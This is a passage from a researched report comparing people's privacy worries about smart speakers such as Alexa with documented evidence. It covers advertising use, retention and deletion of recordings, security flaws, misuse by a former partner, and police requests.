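The experiment used only one account per interest, so some differences could have come from the accounts themselves, though this is less likely because they showed no clear difference before the commands. The accounts also did little else online, whereas a real owner's searches and purchases would affect advertising too. Still, the bids and Amazon's files together are good evidence that the company used Alexa requests for advertising.

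According to Law Street Media's *Amazon Wins Dismissal of Alexa's Voice Data Collection Suit*, Amazon replied that it uses records of customers' transactions with Alexa for advertising, but not their voice recordings. This doesn't contradict the study, which was about records of which skills people used. But an owner who asks for a recipe and then sees an advertisement for saucepans may not care whether Amazon used the recording or a record of the request.

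Iqbal and colleagues found no clear statement in Amazon's policies that it used Alexa interactions in this way. Amazon added one to its Alexa privacy pages after the researchers released their results. But when users sued, a federal judge dismissed the case, ruling that Amazon's policies had allowed the practice, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2024.

The evidence that other companies receive this information is weaker. Of the 450 skills, 31 contacted outside companies, some of which provide advertising or tracking services. Separately, 41 advertisers matched their identifiers for web users with Amazon's, which could help them share data. But the researchers couldn't read the encrypted traffic, and concluded it was unclear whether the skills contributed to the targeting.

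Advertising based on requests to a speaker is documented and common, but advertising based on overheard conversation has not been documented. The experiment did not test for it. Owners have reported advertisements that seemed to follow such conversations, and the plaintiffs in the Google lawsuit made a similar accusation, but neither the reports nor the accusation establishes that it happens.

Speakers also collect information that owners may not think of as data. Schönherr and colleagues found that an Echo stored acoustic fingerprints of certain television commercials so that it could ignore the word "Alexa" in them. When the Echo detected a match, it reported this to Amazon. The researchers warn that Amazon could use these reports to learn what a household watches, but they don't show that it does.

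In Illinois, a judge has let residents sue Amazon as a group under the state's biometric privacy law over the voiceprints that Alexa uses to tell people apart. Levine (2025), in *Amazon Alexa Voice ID BIPA Lawsuit*, gives October 29, 2026 as the mediation date and reports no settlement in an update from that month.

### Recordings that companies kept

Long storage of recordings is the best documented of the feared events, because Amazon acknowledges it. Lasnik found that the company had "clearly and repeatedly disclosed" that it kept recordings.

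It is less clear whether companies fully delete data when users ask. In May 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department accused Amazon of keeping children's voice recordings indefinitely by default and of keeping transcripts after parents asked it to delete their children's data. Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to pay a $25 million penalty. The settlement order required it to delete inactive child accounts and tell users about its retention and deletion practices. It also barred Amazon from creating or improving products with voice and location data that users had asked it to delete.

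The 2026 ruling adds little evidence on whether Amazon broke its promise to delete audio on request. Lasnik assumed for the sake of argument that it had, but he did not have to decide because none of the plaintiffs claimed to have tried to delete anything.

The children's case is good evidence that deletion was sometimes incomplete, but it doesn't show how many requests failed. Only 8% of the owners in the Berkeley survey had ever deleted a recording, so failed deletion is rare among owners as a whole, though it may have been common among the few who requested it.

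### Attacks by outsiders

Security researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in home AI assistants. They have taken control of an Echo they had physical access to, and have found flaws that could have let an attacker obtain an owner's voice history or trick the owner into revealing a password. These demonstrations show that such attacks were possible at the time, but not that criminals carried them out.

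Loynds reports few publicly documented attacks on real Alexa owners since Alexa launched in 2014. As of July 2026, there was no widely known, unpatched way to take over a current Alexa device remotely. Most known attacks required physical access or a mistake by the owner. More serious attacks targeted indoor security cameras.

This is a journalist's overview rather than a systematic count, and it probably misses many attacks on accounts, such as the scams some product reviewers described. Attacks on owners are documented but apparently rare. There seems to be no publicly known case of outsiders stealing a large collection of recordings from Amazon or Google.

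### Former partners and the police

A former resident may be able to connect to a home's assistant without hacking it. On November 9, 2026, the Washington Court of Appeals upheld a five-year domestic violence protection order against a man who had allegedly used Alexa's Drop In feature to connect to a device in his former wife's home. This allegedly happened in November 2021, when a criminal court had already forbidden him to contact her.

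The court record described in Tech Times UK's *Ex-Husband Allegedly Used Amazon Alexa to Spy on Former Wife* (2026) doesn't establish what the ex-husband heard or how he still had access. He was also accused of tracking his former wife's credit card purchases and getting into her email. The order rests on a wider pattern of behaviour, so its approval doesn't prove the allegation about Alexa.

One case cannot show how common such misuse is. It is probably rare among all owners, but official records are likely to miss much of it, since victims may not know someone is listening or may be afraid to report it. The risk also depends on who set up the device and who still has the password after a separation.

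Police access to recordings is also documented, in the Arkansas murder case. That case doesn't show how often police request recordings, and an ordinary owner is unlikely to be the subject of a request. Governments listening live through home speakers is a separate fear, and it has not been documented.

### How the worries compare with the evidence

| Worry | Documented and common | Documented but rare | Not documented |
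|---|---|---|---|
| Eavesdropping | Short accidental recordings | A contact or reviewer hears a private conversation | Constant recording as normal practice |
| Data collection | Advertising based on requests | | Advertising based on overheard talk |
| Storage | Long retention by default | Incomplete deletion | |
| Hacking | | Attacks on individual owners | Theft of recordings on a large scale |
| Other people in the home | | Misuse by a partner or former partner | |
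| Government | | Police requests for recordings | Live listening through speakers |

The table has no row for creepiness because it isn't a specific event that can be checked. Some of the behaviour that people found creepy did happen, such as assistants laughing unprompted in 2018.

How often people report each worry does not match how well it is documented. The gap is largest for storage, which is the easiest worry to confirm but which owners rarely mention unless a researcher asks. This may be because long storage is a constant policy that owners have no occasion to notice, whereas an accidental activation turns on a light and may produce an unwanted reply.

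Hacking was among the top worries in the student and Canadian surveys, but few attacks on speaker owners are known. It makes sense to worry about hacking even if an attack is unlikely, because a thief who gets into an account can do far more harm than an accidental recording of two seconds of television.

Eavesdropping is the worry people mention most often in several studies, and whether it is justified depends on what they mean by it. There is no good evidence that companies routinely record everything a speaker picks up. But in most homes with an Echo, the speaker probably does record a private remark occasionally.

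People are also right to suspect that their requests affect the advertisements they see. They object most to other companies receiving their data, but the evidence that this happens is weaker than the evidence that Amazon itself uses the data.

The comparison partly reflects what researchers can check. They can play television shows near a speaker and count how often it lights up, but they cannot inspect a company's servers for signs of an intruder. This makes frequent, harmless events easier to document than rare, serious ones.

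Another reason misuse within the household is hard to document is that surveys mostly reach people who control a device. A survey would be more likely to include the man in the Washington case than his former wife.
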